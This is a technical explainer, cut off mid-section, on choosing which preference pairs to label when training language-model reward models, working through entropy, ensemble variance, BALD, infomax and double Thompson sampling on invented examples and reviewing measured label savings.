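# Choosing which preference pairs to label: acquisition functions for language-model reward learning and the label savings measured

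## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a label saving is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which response people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model predicts people will prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts preference training as one of three methods that developers now apply after pretraining, along with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions rather than continue text, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

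Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take one person over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. Active learning aims to reduce this work by asking raters only about the pairs that would improve the reward model most. The rule that scores unlabelled pairs is called an acquisition function. Experiments on language models have found anything from no benefit over random choice to a tenfold cut in labels.

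### From a prompt to a training step

For example, a language model writes two responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Response A recommends blotting and cold water, and response B recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. A rater reads both and picks A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the winner and the loser. The row doesn't record how much better A was, or why.

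To learn from that row, the reward model needs a link between its scores and the rater's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Say the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4 (invented numbers). The difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 0.69.

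Training then minimises the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the labelled pairs. Here the rater picked A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the rater picked B, it would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. The size of the pair's loss gradient with respect to each reward is one minus the probability the model gave to the label it received, which is 0.31 if A wins and 0.69 if B wins. If the model already gave the observed label a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, which is the basic reason to think that some labels are more useful than others.

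The reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, this single layer turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data because the model overfits with more. They can then use the reward model to train a language model through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, or to pick the best of N sampled responses.

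The formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to the wine prompt would not change any prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) depends on this property.

DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective of high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and showed that its best solution lets reward be written in terms of probability. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β log(π(response) / π₀(response)), where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving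 a loss on the language model's own probabilities. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the update is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Methods for selecting DPO pairs can use these implied rewards in place of a reward model's scores.

### Two reasons for a prediction of 0.5

Suppose a reward model predicts 0.5 for a pair of wedding toasts, one a run of jokes about the groom and the other a sincere tribute. Half of all raters prefer the jokes and half prefer the tribute, so the right prediction is still 0.5 after ten thousand labels. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from raters' own disagreement or inconsistency.

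In the other, the prompt is a question in Welsh about council tax. One response is right and one is wrong, and nearly every rater who reads Welsh would choose the right one. But the reward model has trained only on English comparisons, so it has no basis for predicting their choice. A modest number of Welsh labels would move the prediction most of the way to 0 or 1. This is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

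A single reward model outputs the same number for both. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck, and tells the cases apart by predicting two people's answers together. One rater's answer about the toast doesn't help predict the next rater's, while the first answer about the tax question nearly determines the second.

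The same distinction has an arithmetic form. Imagine a collection of reward functions that all fit the labels so far, and let p be the chance that each one gives to the first response winning. Then, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, sets out,

variance of the label = (variance of p across the reward functions) + (average of p(1 − p) across the reward functions).

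The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as labels rule out reward functions. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many labels are collected. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a fixed reward and treats all of the raters' inconsistency as randomness in how a reward difference becomes a label. It therefore can't distinguish two equally good answers from two answers on which raters have strong but evenly split preferences, since both pairs call for a reward difference of zero.

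The aleatoric part of the uncertainty can be large. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simulated rater from a reward model trained on human comparisons. It gave the same label twice to the same pair only about 62% of the time on average, which is roughly the rate expected for a pair on which raters split 75 to 25. Labeling uncertain pairs without distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty could therefore waste many labels.

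### Ensembles as a stand-in for all the reward functions that fit

Nobody can enumerate every reward function consistent with a few thousand labels, so an ensemble keeps a handful of them, often ten or fewer. Each member trains on the same task from a different random start, and sometimes on a different resampling of the data. The members should converge where labels are plentiful, so they would all predict something near 0.5 for the wedding toast. For the Welsh question, one might predict 0.1 and another 0.9. The average is about 0.5 in both cases, but the spread differs. Acquisition functions that target epistemic uncertainty compute a score from that spread.

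All of this depends on the members differing where data are thin, and the two common constructions go about it differently.

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a whole network separately for each ensemble member. They started each member as a copy of one pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, then trained every layer on the comparisons. For each member, a coin flip set every comparison's weight to 2 or 0, so each member learned from a different half of the data. The drawback, as *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) points out, is that training has to run once per member and scoring a response means loading several large models at the same time.

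The construction that needs less compute freezes one network and trains several small output heads on top of it. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten heads, each a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units that took as input the last-layer output of Gemini Nano, Google's smallest Gemini model at the time. A penalty kept each head close to its own random starting weights so that the ten did not all become the same. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) used even smaller heads: ten linear ones, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on a frozen model of about two billion parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also puts an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network, and uses their mean as the reward and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

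Studies of preference learning often call this second construction an epistemic neural network, but the term is broader. Osband and colleagues coined it for any network that takes an extra random input, where the variation in output as that input changes represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of whole networks also qualifies, because the extra input selects which member to use.

The standard deviation of the members' rewards can be large even when the members agree on every comparison. Adding a constant to all of a member's rewards leaves the training loss unchanged, so one member's rewards can settle around 3 and another's around −2. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that pulls each head's rewards towards zero, and describes this as a step that practitioners often overlook. The variance of the predicted preference avoids the problem, because each member's prediction depends only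 on differences between its own rewards.

It is less clear whether either construction yields enough real disagreement. Heads on a frozen network can disagree only about how to use the features it already computes. Whole networks have more freedom, but Gleave and Irving suspect that members fine-tuned from a single pretrained model stay too similar. In their view, fine-tuning works with few labels because each member stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members alike.

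The performance of small heads also depends on the starting network. In the *RewardUQ* comparison, they did much better on a network already trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than on a general-purpose one. On the general-purpose network, they fell behind an intermediate design in which each member has its own small set of added weights throughout the network. The comparison scored accuracy and confidence but did not run a labelling loop. The linear heads in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* were also added to a model already trained on preference data. A good frozen network needs the preference labels that a project starting from nothing is trying to save. A public reward model avoids this problem only if its training data resemble the project's own.

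### Prompts, responses and pools

"Selecting pairs" can mean three things, which studies often conflate. Researchers can choose which prompts to collect labels for, which two responses to compare for a given prompt, or which pairs to label from a fixed pool.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used the acquisition function to choose responses but not prompts. They drew prompts uniformly at random, generated 100 responses to each, and used the function to select one of the 4,950 possible pairs. They labeled a pair for every prompt drawn, even when there was little to learn from it. Their random baseline used two responses taken directly from the language model.

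Gleave and Irving started with a pool of 92,858 comparisons of summaries that people had already labelled. They hid the labels and used an acquisition function to choose which 4,096 to reveal. Each pair in a pool comes with its prompt, so this procedure chooses prompts and responses together. It can skip an uninformative prompt, but it cannot create a pair that the pool lacks. The baseline was a random draw from the same pool.

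Pools are convenient because their pairs already have human labels, so experiments can run offline. But Gleave and Irving warn that a pool may understate the benefit of selection, since newly generated pairs could be more informative than any in the pool. New pairs have no human labels yet, so the researcher must keep raters on call or simulate them. A label saving measured in one of these arrangements is weak evidence of the saving in another, even when the acquisition function has the same name in both.

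### Label saving

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the aim of active learning as minimising the labels needed to reach a desired level of performance. The label saving measures success at this aim. It is how many fewer labels the acquisition function needs than random choice to reach the same performance, as a share of the labels that random choice needs. On a plot of performance against number of labels, the difference is the horizontal gap between the two learning curves at that level of performance.

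In a hypothetical example, a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs reaches 65% accuracy with 20,000 labels, meaning that it gives the preferred response the higher reward on 65% of held-out pairs. A model trained on selected pairs reaches the same accuracy with 14,000 labels, so the label saving is (20,000 − 14,000) / 20,000, or 30%.

Many papers instead report the vertical gap, which is the difference in performance at an equal number of labels. If random choice reaches 64% with 14,000 labels (also invented), selection is ahead by only one percentage point but saves 6,000 labels, because the curve is nearly flat there. Where the curve is steep, the same gap might mean a saving of only a few hundred. Converting a vertical gap into a saving requires the rest of the random curve, and where that curve is flat, a small error in measured accuracy produces a large error in the estimated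 saving.

A label saving also depends on the performance level at which it is measured. To reach the level that their baseline reached with 30,000 labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues' best method needed about a tenth as many. They read their curves as showing a smaller advantage at lower levels, though they call the plots inconclusive. They measured performance by win rate rather than accuracy. Win rate is how often the simulated rater prefers the best of 100 responses, as ranked by the reward model, to an ordinary response from the same language model. A reward model could raise its win rate by getting better at identifying excellent responses, with little change in its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

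Accuracy also has a ceiling because raters disagree. If labels repeat only 62% of the time, as with that simulated rater, even a reward model with exactly the right odds for every pair would match at most about 75% of fresh labels. Near such a ceiling, the horizontal gap can be undefined. If the selected pairs bring the reward model to an accuracy that random choice never reaches, there is no baseline label count to divide by. If the selected curve levels off below the random one, the method has no saving at accuracies above that level, regardless of any earlier gains.

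## The main scoring rules, worked on the same numbers

Suppose the budget allows one more label, and there are four unlabelled pairs to choose from. Each of the four reward models in an ensemble has predicted the chance that a rater will prefer the first response in each pair. Pair A is the two wedding toasts, on which every model predicts 0.5. Pair B is the Welsh tax question, on which two models predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1. Pair C is two cover letters, on which some models predict slightly above 0.5 and others slightly below. Pair D is two answers to a sum, one of them wrong, on which three models predict close to 1 and the fourth predicts somewhat less.

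The predictions are invented. The last three columns of the table are scores defined below.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Variance | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wedding toasts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, Welsh tax question | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C, cover letters | 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.07 |
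| D, sum | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.915 | 0.42 | 0.017 | 0.14 |

### Random choice

Random choice ignores all of these numbers and labels each of the four pairs with probability 1/4.

Random selection can work in different ways when the responses are newly generated. Dwaracherla and colleagues took two different responses from a single language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* has 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, then draws two of the answers with equal probability. Those models range from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, so a random pair may well contain one strong answer and one weak one. Two responses from a single model are likely to be closer in quality. A rule that beats one of these baselines may not beat the other.

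### Predictive entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. To score a pair, average the members' predictions to get p̄ and compute h(p̄). The rule labels the pair with the highest value.

A single reward model can also supply p̄, so this score doesn't need an ensemble. With one model, the pair with the highest entropy is the pair with the smallest reward margin, the absolute difference between the two predicted rewards. Margin scores for DPO use the same difference, computed from implied rewards. Gleave and Irving call the entropy rule uncertainty sampling.

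In the table, pairs A, B and C all have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy depends only on the ensemble's mean prediction, so it gives the toasts the same score as the tax question, where one label would show that half of the ensemble is badly wrong.

Choosing pair A wastes the money and also does some harm. Each member has a loss gradient of 0.5 whichever toast wins, so training moves all four members towards the toast this rater happened to like. Averaging that out takes more labels on similar pairs.

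The rule makes more sense in its original setting. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, discuss an earlier version, maximum entropy sampling, which was proposed for predicting continuous quantities with the same measurement noise everywhere. If the noise is constant, the point with the most total uncertainty also has the most epistemic uncertainty. The noise in human preferences isn't constant, since raters agree far more about sums than about toasts. Gleave and Irving suspect that, for summaries, rater noise varies enough to hide the epistemic part.

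### Ensemble variance

Ensemble variance uses the spread of the predictions and disregards how close their mean is to 0.5. With M members and predictions p₁ to p_M, it is

V = (1/M) × Σ (p_m − p̄)².

This score is the variance of the members' predictions, which is the epistemic term in the variance formula from the previous section. For pair A it is zero. For pair B it is 0.4², or 0.16, because every prediction is 0.4 from the mean. The highest possible score is 0.25, when half of the members are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other.

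Variance ranks the pairs B, C, D, A. Some implementations divide by M − 1 instead of M, which multiplies every score here by 4/3 but doesn't change the ranking.

A variance of zero is reliable only if the ensemble members differ enough, though. Members that are too alike might all predict 0.5 on the Welsh question, and the variance would be zero there too. BALD has the same weakness because it uses the same predictions.

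### BALD

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It measures how much a label is expected to tell us about which reward function is right. For an ensemble, the formula is

BALD = h(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ h(p_m).

BALD is the entropy of the ensemble's mean prediction minus the average entropy of its members' individual predictions. It is high when the mean prediction is uncertain but the individual predictions are confident. For pair B, the mean prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since h(0.9) and h(0.1) are equal, so the score is 0.53 bits. For pair A, the mean prediction and every member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0.

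This difference measures how much the label tells us about the reward function. If the four members are equally credible before pair B is labeled, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. When the rater picks the first response, Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave to that label. After normalization, the weights become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the uncertainty falls to 1.47 bits. The other label swaps the high and low weights, so either label removes 0.53 bits, which equals the difference calculated earlier.

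For every pair, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the ensemble's mean prediction minus the mean entropy of its members' predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives this result. The expected information gain is the average logarithm of a reward function's credibility after the label divided by its credibility before. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability that the reward function gave to the label divided by the probability that the whole ensemble gave to it. Averaging the logarithm of this second ratio gives the difference in entropies.

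Working with the second ratio takes much less computing, because the rearranged formula uses only the predictions that the ensemble already makes. The direct approach updates the model once for each possible label of each candidate pair. For the pool of 92,858 summary comparisons that Gleave and Irving used, that would be 185,716 updates to choose a single pair.

Houlsby and colleagues introduced the name BALD and pointed to this advantage. They trace the underlying idea, choosing the measurement with the highest expected information, to Lindley in 1956. They applied the score to pairwise preferences as well as to ordinary classification. Their preference model works like Bradley–Terry, but with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. It represents uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, instead of an ensemble. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024),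 in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, write the score for an ensemble of Bradley–Terry models, which gives the formula above.

On the BALD scale, labeling a pair drawn at random from the four gains 0.18 bits on average, and labeling B gains nearly three times as much. This doesn't translate into a threefold saving in labels, because the bits measure what a label reveals about which member is right, some differences between members may matter little to the project, and pairs like B run out.

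BALD scores each pair separately, so a batch of the 500 highest-scoring pairs to label can contain many near-duplicates. Melo and colleagues address this problem.

### Why variance and BALD disagree about C and D

Variance puts C ahead of D, 0.0225 to 0.017. BALD puts D ahead, 0.14 to 0.07.

This is because a difference of a few percentage points in predicted probability carries more information near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. On pair C, the members predict 0.65 or 0.35. Whichever response wins, the members that favoured it rise from half of the total credibility to 65%, and the label yields 0.07 bits. On pair D, the first response, which all four members favour, has a 91.5% chance of winning, and the label then yields only about 0.015 bits. But if the second response wins, three members had given that outcome a 1% chance and the fourth had given it 31%. The fourth member's credibility rises from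 25% to 91%, and the label yields about 1.43 bits. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.14 bits.

When the disagreement is small, a second-order expansion of the entropy around p̄ gives a direct link between the scores:

BALD ≈ V / (2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄)).

So BALD is roughly the variance divided by the noise expected in the label. The noise term p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 for pair C and 0.078 for pair D. Dividing the variance by it gives 0.065 for C, which matches the BALD score almost exactly, and 0.16 for D, which is a little high because one member is so far from the others. The two scores will usually rank pairs with a mean near 0.5 in the same order, but they differ on pairs where most members are confident.

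Neither ordering is correct in general. BALD's higher score for D is justified only if the members' predictions of 0.99 are well calibrated. If raters click the wrong button on 5% of pairs and the members' predictions are adjusted to allow for it, the score for D falls from 0.14 to 0.08, while the score for C falls only from 0.07 to 0.05. When the members are overconfident, BALD favors pairs where a surprising label is usually a misclick. Variance is less affected because it does not magnify differences between predictions near 0 and 1.

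Researchers sometimes confuse the two scores. Melo and colleagues describe Gleave and Irving's experiment as an application of BALD, but Gleave and Irving selected by the variance of the predicted preference. Fisher-information scores, like BALD, estimate how much a label would narrow down the model's parameters.

### Infomax

So far the pairs have come ready-made. A second example starts one step earlier, with four responses to a single prompt, and asks which two to compare. The prompt is the one about red wine on a wool jumper. Two of the responses are sensible (cold water, diluted vinegar) and two would ruin the jumper (a hot wash, bleach). The ensemble has two members, which give these invented rewards:

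| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Vinegar | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Hot wash | −1 | −4 |
| Bleach | −4 | −1 |

Both members score cold water and vinegar well above the other two. They disagree mildly about which of the two good responses is better and strongly about which of the two poor ones is worse.

"Infomax" is a name that two studies use for picking the pair with the most uncertain preference. Dwaracherla and colleagues measure the uncertainty by variance. Their version has four steps:

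1. Generate the candidate responses and draw M times from the ensemble.
2. For each draw and each pair of responses, compute the predicted chance that the first beats the second.
3. Compute the variance of that chance across the draws.
4. Ask a rater about the pair with the highest variance.

In the experiments, M was 30 and the ensemble had ten heads, so some heads counted more than once. Otherwise, this is ensemble variance applied to pairs that the procedure builds itself.

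The paper's formula for step 2 divides one raw reward by the sum of the two, which is inconsistent with its Bradley–Terry loss. For member 1, the formula would give cold water a probability of 2 / (2 − 1) = 2 of being preferred to the hot wash. It would give the hot wash a probability of −1 / (−1 − 4) = 0.2 against bleach, although member 1 prefers the hot wash. Replacing each reward with its exponential corrects the formula and turns it into the logistic function of the difference, σ(r₁ − r₂). The calculations here use that form.

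For cold water against vinegar, member 1 predicts σ(0.5) = 0.62 and member 2 predicts σ(−0.5) = 0.38, a variance of 0.015. For the hot wash against bleach, the predictions are σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−3) = 0.05, a variance of 0.205. None of the four pairs that mix a good response with a poor one has a variance above 0.002, because both members predict the same outcome with high confidence. Infomax therefore selects the hot wash against bleach for labelling, even though both responses are poor. BALD would choose the same pair, scoring it 0.72 bits against 0.04 for cold water and vinegar. Predictive entropy would score these two pairs equally, since the mean prediction is 0.5 for both.

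The version in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores each pair by the width of an interval around the probability that one response beats the other. It sets lower and upper bounds on each response's reward, β standard deviations either side of the ensemble mean, where the user chooses β. The highest plausible probability that the first response beats the second is σ(upper bound of the first − lower bound of the second), and the lowest is σ(lower bound of the first − upper bound of the second). The rater labels the pair with the largest gap between these two probabilities.

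With β = 1 and two members, the bounds are the two members' rewards. The interval for cold water against vinegar runs from 0.38 to 0.62, a width of 0.245, and the interval for the hot wash against bleach runs from 0.05 to 0.95, a width of 0.905. Both versions of infomax therefore pick the same pair here.

The variance and interval rules can rank pairs differently. On another prompt, member 1 might give two responses rewards of 3 and 2, while member 2 gives them 1 and 0. Both members predict σ(1) = 0.73, so the variance is zero and a variance rule would never choose this pair. The interval version pairs the first response's highest reward with the second's lowest, then does the reverse, and gets a range from 0.27 to 0.95. The width of 0.68 is more than twice the width for cold water against vinegar, entirely because member 1's rewards are two points higher than member 2's. No comparison can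 correct that shift, as the previous section explained. *ActiveUltraFeedback* penalizes such shifts when training its heads, but this may not remove them on prompts unlike those in training.

### Double Thompson sampling

Double Thompson sampling doesn't calculate a score for each pair. In the form that Dwaracherla and colleagues use, it goes as follows:

1. Draw one member of the ensemble at random and take the response that it ranks first.
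2. Draw a member again, independently, and take the response that this one ranks first.
3. If both draws picked the same response, repeat step 2 until they differ.
4. After 30 failed attempts, choose the second response at random from all the candidates.

On the jumper prompt, member 1 ranks cold water first and member 2 ranks vinegar first. Half the time the second draw picks the same member as the first, and the procedure draws again. The chance of 30 failures in a row is about one in a billion, so the rater almost always compares cold water with vinegar, a pair that scored only 0.015 under infomax. The hot wash and bleach can come up only through step 4, however much the members disagree about them, because neither member ranks either first.

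Redrawing can let one head out of ten determine most of the comparisons for a prompt. Suppose nine heads rank one response first and the tenth prefers another. Two independent draws would pick the same response 82% of the time, leaving the rater nothing to compare. With up to 30 redraws, about 96% of comparisons set the majority's favourite against the tenth head's. The labels will quickly confirm that head's preference if it is right, or go towards correcting the head if it is just badly trained. Once all ten agree, every comparison goes to step 4, which sets the favourite against an arbitrary response.

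*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the same name and a similar redraw, but it draws a reward for each response separately, uniformly between that response's lower and upper bounds, and takes the response with the highest draw. On the jumper prompt with β = 1, this again compares cold water with vinegar. The two methods differ on the prompt where one member gives rewards of 3 and 2 and the other gives 1 and 0. Both members rank the first response higher, but separate draws, from 1 to 3 for the first response and 0 to 2 for the second, put the second on top one time in eight. Drawing a whole member keeps its rewards together, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change which response ranks first.

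The method comes from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options from a fixed menu, receives a user's preference between them, and incurs a penalty, called regret, for showing options worse than the best. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate probability distribution for each pair of options, based on how often each has beaten the other. To pick the first option, their algorithm draws a win probability for every pair and takes the option that beats the most rivals in that draw. To pick the second, it redraws the probabilities for pairs that include the first option and takes the rival with the best chance of beating it. The algorithm uses confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the overall winner and rivals already known to beat the first option.

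Wu and Liu's algorithm deliberately has no redraw, so it may compare an option with itself. Once it has found the winner, this is the ideal outcome, because showing the winner twice carries no penalty. Wu and Liu note that such a comparison provides no statistical information. A labelling project pays for information and isn't serving users while it collects labels, so a self-comparison wastes a label.

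The redraw has a closer precedent in the problem of finding the best option with as few measurements as possible. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, observes that ordinary Thompson sampling ends up measuring the apparent best option almost all the time, so it takes very long to establish that no alternative is better. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) describes his variant, top-two Thompson sampling. A first draw finds the apparent best option, then a weighted coin flip determines whether to measure it or to keep drawing until a different option comes out on top and measure that one. A preference pair has room for both options, so the coin flip is unnecessary.

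Wu and Liu proved that their algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons if no two options are exactly tied. The proof relies on comparing the same options repeatedly. The guarantee does not carry over to an ensemble of a few small heads on a frozen network, because a language model writes new responses to each prompt and the ensemble has to generalise across them.

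Double Thompson sampling also avoids checking every possible pair of the 100 responses. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) instead fixes the response with the highest predicted reward as the first of the pair and searches only the other 99 for the second. This saves a modest amount of computation if the rewards are already computed, because running the network on 100 responses takes far more computation than comparing the resulting numbers.

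### What each label on the jumper would teach

Dwaracherla and colleagues raise the objection that infomax can use labels to refine the rewards of responses already known to be poor. Someone who asks about the jumper should never be told to use a hot wash or bleach. A label ranking those two answers therefore looks useless, while a label comparing cold water with vinegar helps decide which answer the person gets.

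That objection fails when there are exactly two members. Suppose the rater prefers the hot wash to bleach. Member 1 predicted this and member 2 did not, so the credibility of member 1 rises from 50% to 95%. Member 1 also scores cold water above vinegar, so the label on the two terrible answers nearly settles which member to trust about the two good ones. A label comparing cold water with vinegar would have moved the credibility only to 62%.

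But this depends on the two disagreements being linked, and there's little reason to expect that in a real reward model. We can remove the link by adding two members, one with member 1's rewards for the good responses and member 2's for the poor ones, and the other with the reverse. The variances for the two pairs stay at 0.015 and 0.205, so infomax still picks the poor pair and double Thompson sampling still picks the good one. But the label on the hot wash and bleach now leaves the ensemble evenly split on cold water against vinegar, so the objection holds again.

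A real reward model falls between these cases. Training adjusts each head's weights instead of reweighting the heads, which changes the predicted rewards for other responses to the extent that the network represents them similarly. A label on bleach might improve predictions about harsh chemicals in general, including on prompts where a harsh chemical is one of the better answers. A score computed from one prompt's rewards doesn't measure how far a label will generalise.

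The better choice also depends on what the reward model is for. If it will pick the best of 100 responses, only the order at the top matters, so the label on the good pair is worth more. If the goal is accuracy on ordinary pairs, the label on the poor pair is worth more, because ranking that pair correctly makes a larger difference to accuracy. If raters' preferences match member 1's odds, a reward model that correctly ranks the hot wash above bleach will match 95% of labels on that pair, and one that reverses the order will match 5%. For cold water against vinegar, the figures are 62% and 38%. Houlsby and colleagues describe information-based selection as a method that does not take into account the decision the model will later serve, which is useful when nobody knows the use in advance but a drawback when the use is known.

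Neither choice suits every training purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also includes rules that favor pairs with a large gap in quality. On this prompt, those rules would pair a good response with a poor one, and both members already predict the outcome of that comparison with confidence.

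## Ensemble variance on human summary comparisons: no gain over random

Choosing comparisons by ensemble variance had some success with simulated robots and video games before Gleave and Irving tried it on a language model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. A rater watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the agent to maximize the model's predicted reward.

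To choose the clips, they trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they would show the rater, had each model predict which clip would win, and kept the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance.

A prediction here could be a probability or a vote for one clip, and the paper does not specify which. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which calls ensemble disagreement the most common uncertainty-based acquisition function, defines it with votes, which give much coarser scores than probabilities. In the four-pair table of the previous section, the members split two against two on both the tax question and the cover letters, so votes would score the two pairs equally, although the members disagree far more strongly about the tax question. With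 three members, a vote is either unanimous or two to one, so only two scores are possible.

### How often it helped robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule by replacing it with random choice while keeping the three reward models. They used 700 labels on each robotics task, averaging over five runs, and 5,500 on each Atari game, averaging over three. They plot the results as learning curves without counting the tasks in which selection helped, and they acknowledge that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving say it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. With so few runs per curve, some of these differences may be due to chance.

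The conditions also suited the method. The labels in this test came from the simulator, which always labeled the clip with the higher true score as preferred and declared a tie when the scores were equal. There was no rater noise, so nearly all of the uncertainty was epistemic, and an acquisition score that doesn't separate noise from lack of data would have performed no worse for it.

Later experiments on control tasks also found gains, of varying size. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated running robot. Starting from 50 labels, the agent scored 41.6 with disagreement-based selection and 34.2 with random selection. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 starting labels. The paper suggests that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train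 a good reward model even with random selection.

In *LEMUR* (2026), using entropy to pick the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates brought only a modest gain, and clip length mattered more than which clips the rater saw. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips.

Labels were also cheap in these tasks. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, so 5,000 labels would take over 400 hours.

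### Selecting 4,096 Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving ran their test in 2022 on pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters and started from a small version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model. For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random from the pool of 92,858, scored them, and revealed the human label for the highest-scoring pair. They repeated this to collect 4,096 labels. The best of 16 random pairs falls on average at about the 94th percentile of the pool's scores, so the selection was fairly strong.

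The study compared random choice with three acquisition functions: predictive entropy, ensemble variance, and a rule it calls Thompson sampling. Across five training seeds, none of the three produced reward models significantly more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs, as tested on 50,719 held-out comparisons. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

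The Thompson rule in this experiment draws one ensemble member at random and picks the data point to which that member gives the highest reward, whereas double Thompson sampling builds a new pair from the responses that two members score highest. The single-draw rule has its own weakness because it compares rewards across 16 candidates from different posts. Comparisons within a post don't constrain a constant added to all of that post's rewards, so the rule's choice may depend partly on arbitrary offsets. Its failure is therefore little evidence about how double Thompson sampling would perform.

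The null result for variance is harder to dismiss, though the experiment may have been unable to detect a moderate benefit. When Gleave and Irving trained the same 417-million-parameter model on all of the comparisons, it reached only 61.8% accuracy (95% confidence interval ±3 points, five seeds). That is about 12 points better than guessing, and the random baseline must have achieved part of that gain with its 4,096 labels. If the intervals on the smaller runs were nearly as wide, an advantage of one or two points would not have been significant. On a flat learning curve, a difference that small can correspond to thousands of labels, so the experiment is better evidence against a big gain in accuracy than against a useful label saving.

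The ensemble also chose pairs from the first label on, when each member's final layer was still random. Its early picks must have been close to arbitrary, as the robot experiment that started from 25 labels would suggest. This probably did little harm over 4,096 labels, but it would have mattered more in the runs that stopped at 1,024.

### Does the variance find the errors?

Gleave and Irving then looked for the cause. Selection could have failed because the ensemble's variance predicted the model's errors poorly, because variance was the wrong selection criterion, or because every pair in the pool was about equally informative.

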